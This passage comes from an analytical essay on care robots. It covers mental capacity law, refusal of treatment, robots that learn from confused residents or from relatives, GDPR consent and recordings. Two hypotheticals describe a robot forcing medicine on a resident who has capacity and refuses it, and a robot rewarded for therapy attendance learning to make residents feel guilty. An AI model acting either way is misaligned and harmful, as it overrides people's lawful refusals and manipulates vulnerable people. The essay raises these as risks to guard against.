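The English and formal versions of the second rule differ. In the English version, the robot waits two hours before giving medicine of low or moderate urgency. In the formal version, the robot must act *within* two hours, so it could act immediately. The formal version also covers only low urgency, which leaves medicines of moderate urgency under the one-minute rule. A family that approved the English text could therefore get a robot that acts much sooner than they expected.

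A more serious problem is that the robot gives critical medicine to someone who is refusing it, and the paper doesn't explain how. The robot's rules depend on how much the person needs the medicine, whereas in many countries the first legal question is whether she can decide for herself.

### Capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult can make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that they can't. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice.

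An adult with capacity can refuse treatment even if the refusal may kill them. In *Re C* (1994), a man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, although his surgeon thought he would probably die without the operation. The court upheld his refusal. A robot that forced insulin on a resident with capacity would be acting unlawfully, even if it did so because insulin is critical.

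If the person in care lacks capacity, carers may act in her best interests, but they have to consider her wishes and look for less restrictive options. They may restrain her only if this is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to the risk.

Capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A resident may be able to choose her lunch but not to weigh the effects of stopping insulin, and she may think more clearly in the morning. If an engineer tried to fix the medicine rules by adding a yes-or-no measure called `hasCapacity`, set on the day she moved in, it would misrepresent the law. The robot could instead store dated assessments by qualified staff for important decisions, and call a person when none applies. It should leave any use of force to people.

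### Learning from the wrong person

A robot that learns from the resident may depend less on strangers' rules, but it can also learn from the resident's confusion. Suppose the cooker's timer starts at 20 minutes and grows by 10% each time the man overrides it. After 12 overrides, the cooker will stay on for about 63 minutes. If most of the overrides came on evenings when he was confused, the system has learned to accommodate his confusion. A fixed maximum of 30 minutes would limit the damage while still letting the timer adapt to him.

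Dementia also raises the question of which wishes are really the person's own. A lifelong vegetarian with dementia might start asking her feeding robot for sausages. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that we should respect the values people lived by while they were competent. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the person who exists now to someone she no longer remembers being. A robot that learns from recent meals will follow the woman's current wishes, in line with Dresser's argument, without anyone having decided that it should.

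Giving priority to the latest instruction doesn't settle the disagreement either. In Olson and colleagues' method for changing norms, a later ban can cancel an earlier permission. But under English law, a valid advance refusal of treatment can remain binding after the person loses mental capacity. A robot would need to know when the person in care gave each instruction and whether she had capacity at the time.

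A robot that learns from relatives can leave the person in care with little say. If her son corrects it 30 times a month and she corrects it three times, and it counts every correction equally, 91% of what it learns from corrections comes from him. He may only be worried about her, but the robot could learn to steer her away from the front door whenever she wants a walk. In England and Wales, being her son gives him no general power to decide for her. She can grant him a lasting power of attorney over her care, but he can use it only for decisions she lacks the capacity to make. The robot's designers could let him teach it how she likes her tea but not let anyone teach it to ignore her refusals.

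A robot might also learn to steer the person in care toward the answer it is rewarded for. Caregivers and therapists in the Swiss study said they know from experience what kind of encouragement works with each resident, and they wanted the robot to adapt in the same way. If engineers rewarded it for every resident who went to therapy, it might learn that making someone feel guilty worked best.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, examine this danger through the law and ethics of informed consent, without running an experiment of their own. They argue that people may respond to a robot as they would to a living being even when they know it is a machine, so informing them may not be enough. They cite one study in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script suited their cultural background. In another, a robot got people to reveal intimate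 information by first sharing "secrets" of its own.

A limit on persuasion would protect residents better than a warning label. One Swiss therapist said staff always try at least twice to motivate a resident. A robot could be limited to two attempts.

### Consent to decisions and recordings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Leenes and colleagues argued in 2017 that care robots probably make such decisions when they provide medication or help with daily life. Explicit consent can make these decisions lawful, but it must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous.

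They left open whether someone must consent to every significant decision or only once, when the robot is set up. Consenting once doesn't suit a robot that learns, because nobody can specify what it will decide next year. Asking every time would soon wear people out. A resident who can't get to bed without the robot may also not feel free to refuse. The regulation entitles people who consent to such decisions to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome, so somebody has to be available to review the robot's decisions.

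Recordings need their own legal basis, and the rules are stricter when they reveal something about a person's health. They may capture visitors and nurses as well as the resident. All the relatives in the Swiss study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. One bystander was happy for the robot to learn personal details through conversation, but not from data that someone else had supplied. These views favour a robot that learns directly from the resident, provided that what she says isn't sent outside her home to train a fleet of robots.

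If the legal basis for the recordings was the consent of the person in care, that person can withdraw it at any time. The maker may then have to delete the recordings, but a policy trained on them will still reflect them unless the maker retrains it without them. A robot with fixed rules may still need a camera, but it can discard most images within seconds, which makes it easier to defend on privacy grounds.

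The maker should therefore ask for consent to training separately from consent to care. A resident who doesn't want to be recorded for the next software update should still get help with her cardigan.
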